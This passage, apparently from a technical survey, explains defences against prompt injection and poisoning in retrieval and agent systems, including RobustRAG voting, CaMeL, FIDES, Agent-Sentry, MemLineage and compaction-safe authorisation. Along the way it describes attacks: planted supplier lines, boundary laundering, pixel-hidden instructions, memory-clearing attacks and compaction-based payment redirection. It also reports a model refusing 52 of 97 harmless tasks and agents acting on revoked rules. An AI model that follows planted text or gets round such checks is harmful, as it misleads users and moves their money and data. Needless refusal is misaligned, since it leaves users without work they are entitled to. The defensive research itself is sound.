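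Companies can reduce the problem by limiting who may add documents and checking new ones before indexing them. This works for a buying policy that one department is responsible for, but not for the open web, where anyone may publish.

### Answering separately and voting

When several sources cover the same fact, the software can have the model answer from each passage separately and then choose the answer with the most votes. If eight of ten passages produce one answer and two produce another, the software chooses the first. A single false passage can't override the others by being more persuasive, because it has only one vote.

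Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up. An attacker replaces $k$ passages (here $k$ counts the replaced passages, not all the results). The attacker does most damage by replacing passages that supported the leader with ones that support the runner-up. Each replacement takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, so the leader still wins if

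$$n_1-k>n_2+k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n_1-n_2>2k$$

If the original answer has eight votes and the alternative has two, the lead is six. An attacker who replaces two passages can reduce this to six votes against four, and the original answer still wins. Replacing three can produce a five-to-five tie, so the result is no longer certain. If the attacker can only add passages without displacing any, each added passage changes the lead by one vote instead of two, so the original answer is certain to win if its lead is larger than the number of added passages, $k$.

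Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a system called RobustRAG on this idea. In the simplest version, they count only the votes of the genuine passages that remain after the attack, and require the leading answer's margin among them to exceed the number of planted passages. This gives the same result in the worst case, but can also show that an answer is safe when the displaced passages hadn't supported the leader. For example, if three planted passages displace one of the leader's eight votes and both of the runner-up's two, and all three vote for the runner-up, the leader still wins by seven to three.

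Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each separate answer and count how many answers contain each keyword. It then gives the model only the frequent keywords, and the model writes the final answer without seeing the passages. A planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count.

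On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer whatever an attacker wrote, as long as the number of planted passages stayed within the limit, which was one passage out of ten in most of their tests. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which testing against a fixed set of attacks can't show.

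### When voting fails

The guarantee holds only if attackers control a limited number of passages, which the software can't check by looking at the votes. If attackers control most of the useful passages, their answer wins. This is most likely for obscure questions, where few legitimate pages exist and attackers can fill the results with a handful of new ones.

Counting passages instead of sources helps an attacker, because an index that splits one poisoned document into ten chunks can give that document ten votes. The software should therefore allow one vote per document or, better, one per independent author. Overcounting can also happen without an attack, since ten news sites that reprint the same press release amount to one source.

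Voting also requires several passages that can each answer the question. Only the supplier's own offer states the price that Ana needs, so there is nothing to compare it with. Other questions require combining facts from two documents. RobustRAG can put several passages in each group, which helps with such questions but leaves fewer votes, and one bad passage can then corrupt the whole group's answer. Answering from ten passages separately takes ten model calls, plus another to write the final answer.

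A method for voting on answers can't be applied directly to choosing which documents to retrieve. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that the usual guarantee covers a single winner, whereas a search returns several documents. A poisoned document can therefore enter the context without ranking first. Returning only the top document would restore the single winner but make the answers worse.

Newer methods compare passages in other ways. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for agreement in the model's internal numbers. It held the success rate of two types of attack to at most 11%, while the rate often exceeded 30% under competing defences. *PRA-RAG* (2026) calculates a limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text, but it mainly defends against false information, not planted instructions.

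When sources disagree, *Socrates-RAG* (2026) instead identifies a fact that one of the competing answers depends on and searches for a new record that would confirm or refute it. In a test with 48 invented cases, this raised the rate of safe, correct results by 14.6 percentage points over the comparison method, but it did better in only 8 cases, worse in 1 and the same in 39. The idea suits Ana's problem better than a vote does. If, according to the offer, the other supplier has stopped production, her assistant could look for a notice from that supplier.

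### What a probable answer can decide

Whether a scanner or a trained model is accurate enough depends on what happens when it is wrong. Suppose a company receives 5,000 hostile emails a year and its scanner catches 99% of them, so 50 reach an assistant. The company may accept that if the worst result is a misleading summary that Ana will compare with the original offers, but it shouldn't if any of the 50 emails could redirect a payment.

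A scanner's score is therefore useful for deciding which passages to leave out, which sources to rank lower and when to ask a person. Like the gateway checks that read text, it should only be able to restrict what the agent may do. False alarms can still do harm, and an attacker can cause them deliberately by adding suspicious text to a genuine document so that the scanner withholds it.

Exact checks on origin can justify more trust, but only in the fact they establish. A valid signature can be a reason to treat a price as the supplier's own offer, but not to follow the supplier's instructions. A vote among sources can settle a published price if the lead is large enough and the company has reason to believe that most of the sources are honest and independent.

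For Ana's comparison, the control layer could label the offer as the supplier's statement, remove the line addressed to the assistant and check the web price against other sites. It may still miss another such line elsewhere in the offer. Restrictions that hold even if the text has misled the model should therefore determine whether the assistant can send a confidential file or change a bank account number.

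## Limiting what untrusted text can influence

The line in the supplier's offer can do harm only if it changes what the assistant does. Information-flow control limits that influence without requiring software to understand the text. The software labels each item, copies the label to anything the agent derives from it, and checks the labels before a tool runs.

### Labels and how they combine

Denning set out the mathematical basis in 1976. Each item has a confidentiality label, which determines who may receive it, and an integrity label, which determines how far it may influence actions. The labels form a lattice, which means that any two labels have exactly one least strict label that is at least as strict as both.

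In the simplest version, an item is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. A personnel rule might be secret and trusted, while a web page is public and untrusted. Text that draws on both is secret, because it may reveal the rule, and untrusted, because the page's author may have influenced it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe a finer version that lists the permitted readers of each item. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines them. For a text $z$ derived from items $x$ and $y$, the rule is

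$$R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y),\qquad I(z)=\min\{I(x),I(y)\}$$

where $R$ is the set of permitted readers and $I$ is 1 for trusted items and 0 for untrusted ones. Combining items can therefore remove readers or lower integrity, but never the reverse.

A tool call may run only if

$$I(\text{call})\ge m\quad\text{and}\quad C\subseteq R(\text{data})$$

Here $I(\text{call})$ is the lowest integrity of anything that influenced the call, $m$ is the integrity the tool requires, and $C$ is the set of people who will receive the data. Each condition is useful on its own. With only the recipient check, planted text can still make the agent send an email, but only to people allowed to read its contents. The integrity check alone doesn't stop secrets from leaving, but they can leave only through calls that trusted text led to, which Costa and colleagues presume to be intentional.

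### Three items and an email tool

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to compare prices and email the result to her manager, who also works in purchasing. The assistant retrieves three items:

| Item | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Buying policy | Purchasing staff | Trusted |
| First supplier's offer | Purchasing staff and that supplier | Untrusted |
| Web page on prices | Anyone | Untrusted |

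A comparison that draws on all three is untrusted, and only purchasing staff may read it. Ana's own request counts as trusted and public. The company requires trusted text to determine who receives an email, but it allows untrusted text in the body. The rule then gives these results:

| Proposed recipient | Source of the address | Sources of the body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's manager | Ana's request | All three items | Allowed |
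| The first supplier | Ana's request | Offer and web page | Allowed |
| The second supplier | Ana's request | All three items | Blocked, because this supplier may not read the policy or the offer |
| An unknown address | The offer | Web page | Blocked, because untrusted text chose the recipient |

If the model has read Ana's request and the offer in the same context, the software can't identify which of them determined the address. The cautious solution is to give everything the model writes the combined label of its whole context. But then the assistant couldn't even email Ana's manager after reading the offer, because the address would count as untrusted.

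*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) observes that a context's label can quickly become too restrictive in this way. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two models, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. For Ana's request, it would work like this:

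1. The privileged model receives Ana's request and descriptions of the tools, but no retrieved text. It writes a short program that carries out the request.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, stores each tool's result in a variable without showing it to the privileged model.
3. When the program needs information from a retrieved text, a quarantined model reads the text and answers. This model can't call tools.
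4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value came from and checks the company's policy before every tool call.

The program might look like this:

```
offers = search_index("current supplier offers")
prices = read_page("market prices")
table  = quarantined_model("Compare these prices", offers, prices)
send_email(to="Ana's manager", body=table)
```

The planted line in the offer reaches only the quarantined model. It may corrupt the table, but it can't add a second email, because the program sends only one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can make only the tool calls allowed by a plan based on trusted information.

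Untrusted text can still affect which of the plan's steps run. If the program accepts any offer that promises delivery within ten days, a supplier can get its offer accepted by making that promise. The text can also change the data passed to a permitted call, for example by getting confidential figures into the table. CaMeL's policies on data and recipients are meant to stop such leaks.

The privileged model has to write code to process tool results it will never receive, so it must be given their format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every tool's output before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks.

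### CaMeL with current models

AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work, contains 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals in four settings. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 tests. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues reported results on a version that divides each setting's tools among several specialised agents, which take instructions from a coordinating agent. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

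| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL to groups of agents. Both systems were tested without any policies on data, so the figures reflect only the protection from planning before reading untrusted text.

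Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general immunity, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large-scale study. Flash Lite's low attack success rate probably reflects its limited ability to complete tasks. It completed only 27.8% of them even when there was no attack, so it may often have failed at the attacker's task too.

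CaMeL also makes agents less capable. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for those two models. Better planning seems to reduce the loss, though not evenly across models.

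Fable 5's AgentDojo results are harder to interpret. The model refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. At least some of those refusals must have occurred under CaMeL, because the model completed 69.1% of the tasks without CaMeL.

### When one agent instructs another

When each agent used CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded all exploited the same weakness, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with GPT-5.2 and a request to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

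One agent fetched the records, and the coordinating agent had them summarised. Neither agent's planning model read the planted instruction. But the coordinating agent put the summary into a message telling a third agent what to send. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the instruction and added the email.

Multi-CaMeL divides such messages into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model can read, and data in variables, which it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The sending agent can therefore write "send the attached summary to Julie", but it can't paste the summary into the instruction.

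### FIDES: hiding text until the agent needs it

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed FIDES for the ordinary agent loop, where the model chooses each step after receiving the previous result. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result with labels, which can differ between fields. An email's date might be trusted, for example, while its text is untrusted.
2. The software compares each label with the label of the context so far. If adding a field would make the context's label stricter, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0`.
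3. The model can use this name in a later tool call. The software then substitutes the stored text, keeping its label.
4. To find something out from hidden text, the model can question an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
5. The model can also open a variable. The text then enters the context, and every later tool call chosen from that context inherits its label.
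6. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's policy.

If a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails, the agent can have the isolated model write the summary and then pass it to the messaging tool by name. The emails then affect what the message contains, but not who receives it or whether the agent sends it.

FIDES can also limit how much information an answer carries. A yes-or-no answer to "does the offer include delivery?" carries one bit, which is too little to encode an email address. A policy may therefore let the answer influence an action even though the offer is untrusted. The supplier can still lie about delivery. The policy should also limit repeated questions, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

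On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack when it enforced suitable policies. With GPT-4o it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, and with o1 it completed 16% more. Without policy checks, every design tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks. The protection therefore comes from the policy checks, while hiding text lets the agent do useful work under strict policies.

The hiding itself reduces task completion. With the policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent. Both models date from 2024, so the gap may be different today. When Wang and colleagues wrote their survey, they listed FIDES and Agent-Sentry, but not CaMeL, among the systems that hadn't yet passed peer review.

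### Learning which actions are normal

CaMeL and FIDES depend on people to write policies, whereas Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, propose learning an agent's normal behaviour from its earlier runs. Their system records whether each argument of a tool call came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. It then checks each action in up to three layers:

1. A classifier examines 17 features, such as the order of the tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It estimates the probability that the action is malicious. The system allows the action below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards and passes anything in between to the next layer.
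2. A lookup compares values such as recipients and account numbers with those from earlier legitimate runs. It allows known values from trusted sources and passes the remaining cases on.
3. A language model compares the action with the user's request and allows or blocks it.

The sources matter because the same address can be legitimate in one task and dangerous in another. In the test data, some users ask the agent to email Lily White, while in other runs the request comes from a planted instruction. A list of approved addresses would either allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry can block the email requested by the planted instruction because the user never asked for it.

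Across 5,380 recorded runs, the classifier made 96.1% of decisions, the lookup 0.8% and the model 3.1%. For the shopping agent, the model made 15% of decisions because legitimate values often came from product pages. The system allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The judging model alone did about as well, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With a less carefully prepared prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The other two layers therefore mainly make the system faster and less dependent on a judge that an attacker might fool. The full system added 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds for the judge alone.

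Agent-Sentry did less well on the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks:

| System | Harmless tasks completed or allowed | Attacks blocked | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry with a classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.3 s |
| Agent-Sentry with rules | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.5 s |
| Agent-Sentry with rules fitted to the test runs | 95.1% | 94.3% | 5.5 s |
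| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.3 s |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.6 s |

Sequeira and Iqbal give the 95.1% figure in their summary, noting as justification that the policies for Progent and CaMeL also drew on the complete test environment. But a system should do better on test runs it has already processed, so the results in the first two rows better predict performance on new tasks.

The comparison with CaMeL is also uneven. Agent-Sentry judged recordings of another agent doing the tasks. CaMeL can't process recordings, so it had to do the tasks itself. Some of CaMeL's failures may therefore reflect poor planning rather than excessive restrictions.

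The agent's model reports the source of each argument, and planted text could influence that report. Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports against the original text, which reduces the risk without removing it. Sequeira and Iqbal also acknowledge that a fake invoice resembling a real one could lead the judge to accept the attacker's account number.

### Signed labels for tool results

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) moves the record of sources out of the agent's control. The system works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and is designed to counter instructions hidden in images. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in the pixels of a logo in an email signature. A text scanner would miss it, but an image tool may later extract it and return it to the agent as ordinary output.

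Their defence has four steps:

1. When a registered decoding tool returns text, the MCP software labels the text as untrusted and signs the label with a secret key.
2. It stores the label in its own record and gives the agent a reference to it.
3. If the agent passes the result to another agent through the MCP software, the software marks the second agent's context as untrusted too.
4. Before a critical action, such as sending an email, the software consults its record of the arguments and the context. It blocks the action if either has an untrusted source.

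A signature alone wouldn't be enough, because a compromised agent could read a harmless settings file, obtain a genuine "trusted" label for it and present that label with a harmful request. The software keeps its own record that untrusted text has also entered the context, so it blocks the request.

In a test of 24 attacks, all succeeded without a defence. A keyword scanner and a pattern-matching program each let 15 through, while signed labels stopped all 24. Unsigned labels also stopped all 24 within one system, but failed when a compromised agent forged a label for a server outside that system. Signing and checking a label took about 17 microseconds.

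The system initially blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number from a scanned document. After an authorised approval for that number, all three tasks succeeded. The approval was recorded and covered only that number, so other text from the same tool remained untrusted. Three tasks are too few to estimate how often such approvals would be needed.

The protection also depends on registering every decoding tool. The software trusts the output of an unregistered tool unless the tool's input was untrusted. Yocam and colleagues confirmed that an attack through an unregistered decoder succeeds. To protect Ana against ordinary text in offers and web pages, her company would also have to register the tools that read them.

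### When labels block too much

The strongest practical objection to information-flow control is that labels spread until the agent can do very little. After a long run, almost everything in the context may derive from some email or web page. CaMeL's 31% completion rate supports this concern, and Sequeira and Iqbal cite a 0% result for CaMeL on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks.

More precise labels avoid unnecessary restrictions. FIDES can label one field of a result as untrusted without restricting the others. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that finds which messages influenced an answer and has the model rewrite it from only those messages, so the new answer needs only their labels. This helps if an untrusted page turned out to be irrelevant, but not if the answer depended on it.

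*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a sub-agent call tools after it reads untrusted text, so it can react to what it reads, unlike CaMeL's quarantined model. The sub-agent's label records which site influenced it and limits what it can do from then on. For example, it might be able to search for another web page but not send an email.

The remaining cases need an exception, granted either by a person or by a rule that accepts limited answers. Exceptions are easier to justify for a single value than for a whole document. Ana can check an account number against an earlier invoice in a few seconds, but she can't easily confirm that a 20-page offer contains nothing harmful.

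### Tasks that follow outside text

An agent can't fully plan some requests before it reads outside text. If Ana asks her assistant to complete today's tasks from her to-do list, the list has to determine the actions. If she asks it to pay the bill in a file, the action is clear, but the account number and amount come from the file. A rule against all influence from outside text would make both requests impossible.

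An assistant can legitimately follow instructions in untrusted text if the user has delegated the decision to that text, but the delegation needs limits. If Ana asks an assistant to act on a to-do list, for example, it could read the entries, propose a plan and get her approval before it gains access to any new tools. The entries can count as trusted if only Ana can edit the list, but if colleagues can add entries, each one needs to be labeled with its author.

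Ana could include the account number in her request to pay the bill and let the file supply only the amount. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that real users would often give at least one such detail, whereas AgentDojo's tasks usually leave them all to the file. Strict systems may therefore look less useful on the benchmark than they would be in an office. But people also use assistants to avoid looking up account numbers, so the difference may be smaller than Sequeira and Iqbal expect.

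### A bad decision without a forbidden flow

Ana's assistant has to let the offer influence its comparison. Suppose the supplier adds that "leading experts consider us the most reliable company in Europe", and the assistant ranks that supplier first. A check on tool calls would not block this, because the claim contains no instruction, no confidential data has reached the wrong person, and Ana asked for a ranking.

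*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* uses the term instruction integrity for its requirement that actions trace back to the user, and data-flow integrity for its limits on the data in tool calls. The supplier's sentence violates neither. But if it changed the ranking, it broke judgment integrity, which requires the agent's decision to stay the same when someone adds text that is irrelevant to the task:

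$$J(q,d\oplus\delta)=J(q,d)$$

where $q$ is the user's request, $d$ is the data the agent must read, $J$ is the agent's decision, and $\delta$ is any irrelevant addition. If the claim about experts has no bearing on which offer is better, the ranking should be the same with and without it. A true and relevant statement about delivery times may change the ranking.

The paper rates CaMeL as fully enforcing instruction and data-flow integrity, but not judgment integrity. CaMeL's planning model does not see the offer, but its quarantined model still has to judge it, and flattering language can affect that judgment. Boundary laundering shows that the rating for instruction integrity holds only within a single agent.

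Judgment integrity is also difficult to enforce because someone has to decide what is irrelevant. An award might matter if it came from an independent laboratory, but it shouldn't if the supplier invented it. A developer can add irrelevant sentences to old offers and check whether the rankings change. This can reveal a weakness, but passing a finite number of these tests doesn't prove that the equation always holds. Some models give different answers to identical inputs, so the developer has to compare repeated runs.

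When the criteria are clear, the company can reduce the problem by leaving less to the model's judgment. The model could extract each offer's price, delivery time and warranty, and ordinary software could rank the suppliers using weights that Ana chose. Praise elsewhere in the offer could affect the ranking only by causing an extraction error, which is easier to detect than a biased overall opinion.

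### What the guarantee covers

When CaMeL or FIDES enforces the rule for tool calls, planted text can't cause a call that only trusted content may influence, unless the policy allows an exception. The agent also can't directly send data to anyone the data's label excludes. Both limits hold no matter how persuasive the text is or how many times the attacker tries.

FIDES's guarantee covers the data that tools receive, but not everything an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent emails a supplier only if a secret budget exceeds €50,000. Receiving the email tells the supplier something about the budget, even if the email doesn't mention money. The order and timing of tool calls can reveal information in the same way. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent these leaks, because preventing them would rule out nearly every visible action after the agent reads anything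 secret.

The check must also cover the choice of tool, because some harmful calls have no arguments to label. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) describes an attack in which a planted instruction makes an agent add the attacker's access key to an account, read emails and clear its own memory. The memory-clearing command takes no arguments, so a check on arguments alone would allow it. FIDES labels both the choice of tool and the arguments.

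Some policies also need to take earlier actions into account, because steps that are each permitted can be harmful in sequence. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local" because they don't naturally express rules about sequences of steps. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could check the whole history of a run with a simple extension.

All these guarantees assume that the tools do only what their descriptions say. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* treats this as a separate property, tool integrity, and cites an audit of 42,447 third-party agent add-ons that found at least one security flaw in 26.1% of them. An email tool that secretly copies every message to its developer can leak data despite a correct check, because the copying happens after the check has allowed the call.

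Above all, data must be labeled correctly when it enters the system. If the connector labels the supplier's offer as trusted because of the folder it is in, FIDES will show the offer to the planning model and allow the offer to influence consequential actions. CaMeL is less vulnerable to this mistake because it hides every tool result from the privileged model, but its data policies would still rely on the wrong label.

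Ana can cause the same problem by pasting the offer into her request. Both systems treat the request as trusted by default, so the planted line would reach the planning model as if Ana had written it. The interface could provide a separate field for pasted text and label everything in it as untrusted.

Labeling trusted content as untrusted is less dangerous than the reverse, because it only blocks legitimate actions or causes unnecessary approval requests. Items without an integrity label should therefore count as untrusted. Anything the assistant stores must also keep its labels. Otherwise, the assistant could reread last week's summary of the offer and treat the supplier's instructions in it as trusted.

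## Stored conversations, memory and summaries

Suppose an assistant summarised a supplier's offer in a note for Ana last week. Ana had permission to read the offer then, but the permission check covered only her, on that day, for that task. When the assistant retrieves the note later, a colleague may be asking instead, or Ana may have lost access to the offer. The note also may not show that its contents came from an outsider.

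Text can return in five ways, each of which tends to lose different information:

| Route | What returns | What often gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Chunks and replies from earlier turns | A later withdrawal of access |
| Long-term memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The mark that text came from outside |
| Automatic summary | A model's account of earlier turns | Who said what |
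| Cached answer | The answer to a similar question | The identity of the original requester |
| Deleted index entry | A vector that is still on disk | The deletion itself |

### Text that stays in the conversation

If the assistant fetches ten chunks at each of nine steps, the context holds 90 chunks at the tenth step, and the search filter has tested each only once. The server can check them again before each model call and remove a contract that Ana is no longer allowed to see. This helps only partly, because the assistant's own replies may repeat the contract's price.

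The requester can also change during a conversation. Suppose Ana adds Ben to the conversation and he asks a question. The new search uses his permissions, but the model also receives everything the assistant fetched for Ana. Before the model answers, the software has to check the whole history against Ben's permissions or start him with an empty history.

To save time, model servers store the intermediate numbers that a model computes for a passage, called a key-value (KV) cache, and reuse them when the passage appears again. Those numbers also depend on the text that came before the passage, so reusing them can reveal that text. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) describes a small test in which a family name appeared only in the earlier text. When the server reused the cache, the model reproduced 35 of 100 such names. It reproduced none when the researchers computed the cache without the text containing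 the name. A server should therefore compute shared caches without any user's text in front of the passage.

### Memory that keeps outdated records

Many memory systems mark an outdated record as invalid but keep it, so people can later reconstruct what the agent knew. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether the mark stops an agent from acting on the record. They stored an old company rule and its replacement in five memory systems, then asked agents to make a decision that depended on the rule. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new rule forbade it.

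Two systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned the old rule every time and ranked it above the new one, although the researchers had switched off the mem0 setting that normally hides expired records. Across nine models, agents then took the forbidden action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

A filter that removed marked records before the agent read them cut the forbidden actions to zero. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts left the rate at 37.2%, because the model received only the text of the two rules and couldn't tell which was current.

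### How MemLineage tracks where a memory came from

A record can also be dangerous without being outdated. If an agent summarises a hostile web page and stores the summary, the store contains a genuine note by a trusted writer. A signature on the note proves that the agent wrote it, but not what the agent had read. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, propose a system that records both. It works as follows:

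1. The software records each entry's writer, time, trust level and sources, and signs the record with the writer's private key. Anyone who changes the trust level invalidates the signature.
2. It adds a fingerprint of the entry to a log. The log combines all the fingerprints into one final value, so changing an old one changes that value. Deleting an entry adds a deletion notice and leaves the original fingerprint in place, so nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
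3. A new entry inherits the riskiest trust level among the earlier entries that strongly influenced it.
4. Before an entry returns to the prompt, the software checks its signature and its place in the log. It drops the entry if either check fails, and otherwise attaches the trust label to the text.
5. Before a sensitive tool call, the software checks which entries supplied the arguments. It can refuse the call, ask the user, remove the untrusted entries and try again, or replace an untrusted value with a trusted one.

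Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). For a new entry $c$ with sources $p$, the inherited level is

$$\text{trust}(c)=\max_{p:\,w(p,c)>\tau}\text{trust}(p)$$

This adds a threshold $\tau$ to the usual rule for combining integrity labels. The weight $w$ runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much a source influenced the new entry. The simplest version gives every retrieved source a weight of 1. Another version uses a second model to estimate the weights, so that a source with little influence doesn't restrict the new entry.

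The threshold also creates a weakness. Suppose the second model gives the first summary of a web page a weight of 0.9, and each summary of the previous one gets 0.7 times its weight. The fifth summary has a weight of $0.9\times0.7^4\approx0.22$. If the threshold is 0.3, this summary falls below it and loses the "external" label, and MemLineage by default treats an entry with no strong source as trusted. It also treats an entry as trusted if the agent stores it without recording its source.

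A company can reverse the default and refuse sensitive actions that rely on entries without a recorded source. Ouyang and Hou found that this closes the second gap but blocks one of their four harmless workflows, which involved a reminder the user had stored directly.

### What MemLineage stopped and what it cost

The main test used a script without a live model. With no defence, all three types of attack succeeded. Signatures alone stopped the attack in which an unknown writer planted an entry, but not the two that used entries with valid signatures. MemLineage stopped all three. The script fixes the agent's actions, so the result confirms that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

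In a test with live models, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden tool call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With the MemLineage defence, neither model made the call, but Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%.

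MemLineage was also tested on six banking cases from AgentDojo. An agent set up to trust tool output carried out the attack in all six cases without a defence and in none with MemLineage. A normal agent carried out the attack in only one case, even without a defence. Replacing untrusted values let the normal agent finish five of the six tasks, compared with two when it had no defence. However, the replacement values came from the benchmark's own answers, which stood in for trusted bills. A company would need a real source, such as invoices that its bank has verified.

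Storing an entry took 0.21 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.72, which is negligible next to a model call. These times exclude the extra model call for each stored entry when a second model estimates the weights. Proving that an entry is in the log may also become slow as the log grows. A proof took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 with 256, about 18 times as long for 16 times the entries. Ouyang and Hou describe the growth as logarithmic, which would only have doubled the time. At the measured rate, a proof would take more than a second with a million entries, although a more efficient program should avoid this.

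MemLineage tracks influence but doesn't track who is allowed to read each entry. The assistant's note could pass every check and still contain prices that Ben isn't allowed to see, so each entry also needs a list of permitted readers.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

When a conversation approaches the model's input limit, the agent's software asks a model to condense the earlier turns, a step called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects systems such as Progent, which derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the summary as a user message. Progent takes the request from the latest user message, so it would treat a summary of emails and web pages as the user's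 own words.

In one test, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks the agent what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and states a different account number as plain data, with no instruction. After compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. A policy based on the user's own messages never allowed a payment to the attacker's account. A policy based on the summary allowed it in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or in 59% when GPT-5.5 wrote the policy. An agent acting on the summary-based policy paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

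Recent models are good at flagging planted instructions when they summarise. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's details in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them from a planted instruction. They rarely flagged an account number written as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that this problem has no purely textual solution. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote it, then

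$$p_L-p_A\le \text{TV}(P_L,P_A)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how well the best possible reader could tell legitimate text from forged text. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if the reader can always tell them apart. If the distance is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of legitimate notices must also accept at least 85% of forged ones.

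Restrictions can also disappear. In 410 banking cases where the summary left out the attacker's account, 78 of the resulting policies still allowed the attacker's transfer, mostly because they placed no restriction on the recipient.

The proposed remedy gives the agent the summary but bases its permissions only on what the user wrote. The software uses a secret key to tag each user message when it arrives, and copies the messages unchanged across the compaction in a numbered, authenticated list. It checks every tag, the order and the number of messages before a policy is derived. If a message is missing, altered or repeated, the agent gets no permissions. The software checks the number because an attacker might otherwise drop a later message in which the user cancelled a payment.

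Fei and colleagues tested the remedy on 40 attacked AgentDojo tasks:

| Basis for the policy | How the agent receives the summary | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | As a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest request only | As a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| All authenticated user messages | As a user message | 0 | 13 |
| All authenticated user messages | As a tool result | 0 | 19 |

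Without compaction, the agent completed 27 tasks and carried out two attacks. In this test, moving the summary into a tool result worked almost as well as the full remedy. The full remedy has a clearer advantage when an earlier message contains a limit. In the rent test, a policy based only on the latest request never restricted the recipient, because the user had stated the account number earlier.

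The checks took at most 0.4 milliseconds. The agent in this test was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the sessions were replays, so completion rates in current products may differ. The remedy can't protect a value that the user tells the agent to take from a document, as in "pay the account on the invoice".

OpenAI made a simpler change in October 2026, so that Codex's reviewing model attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built their own version of this rule. It worked as well as their remedy within one running program, but it accepted copied messages when the conversation passed through a file the agent could edit.

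### Cached answers

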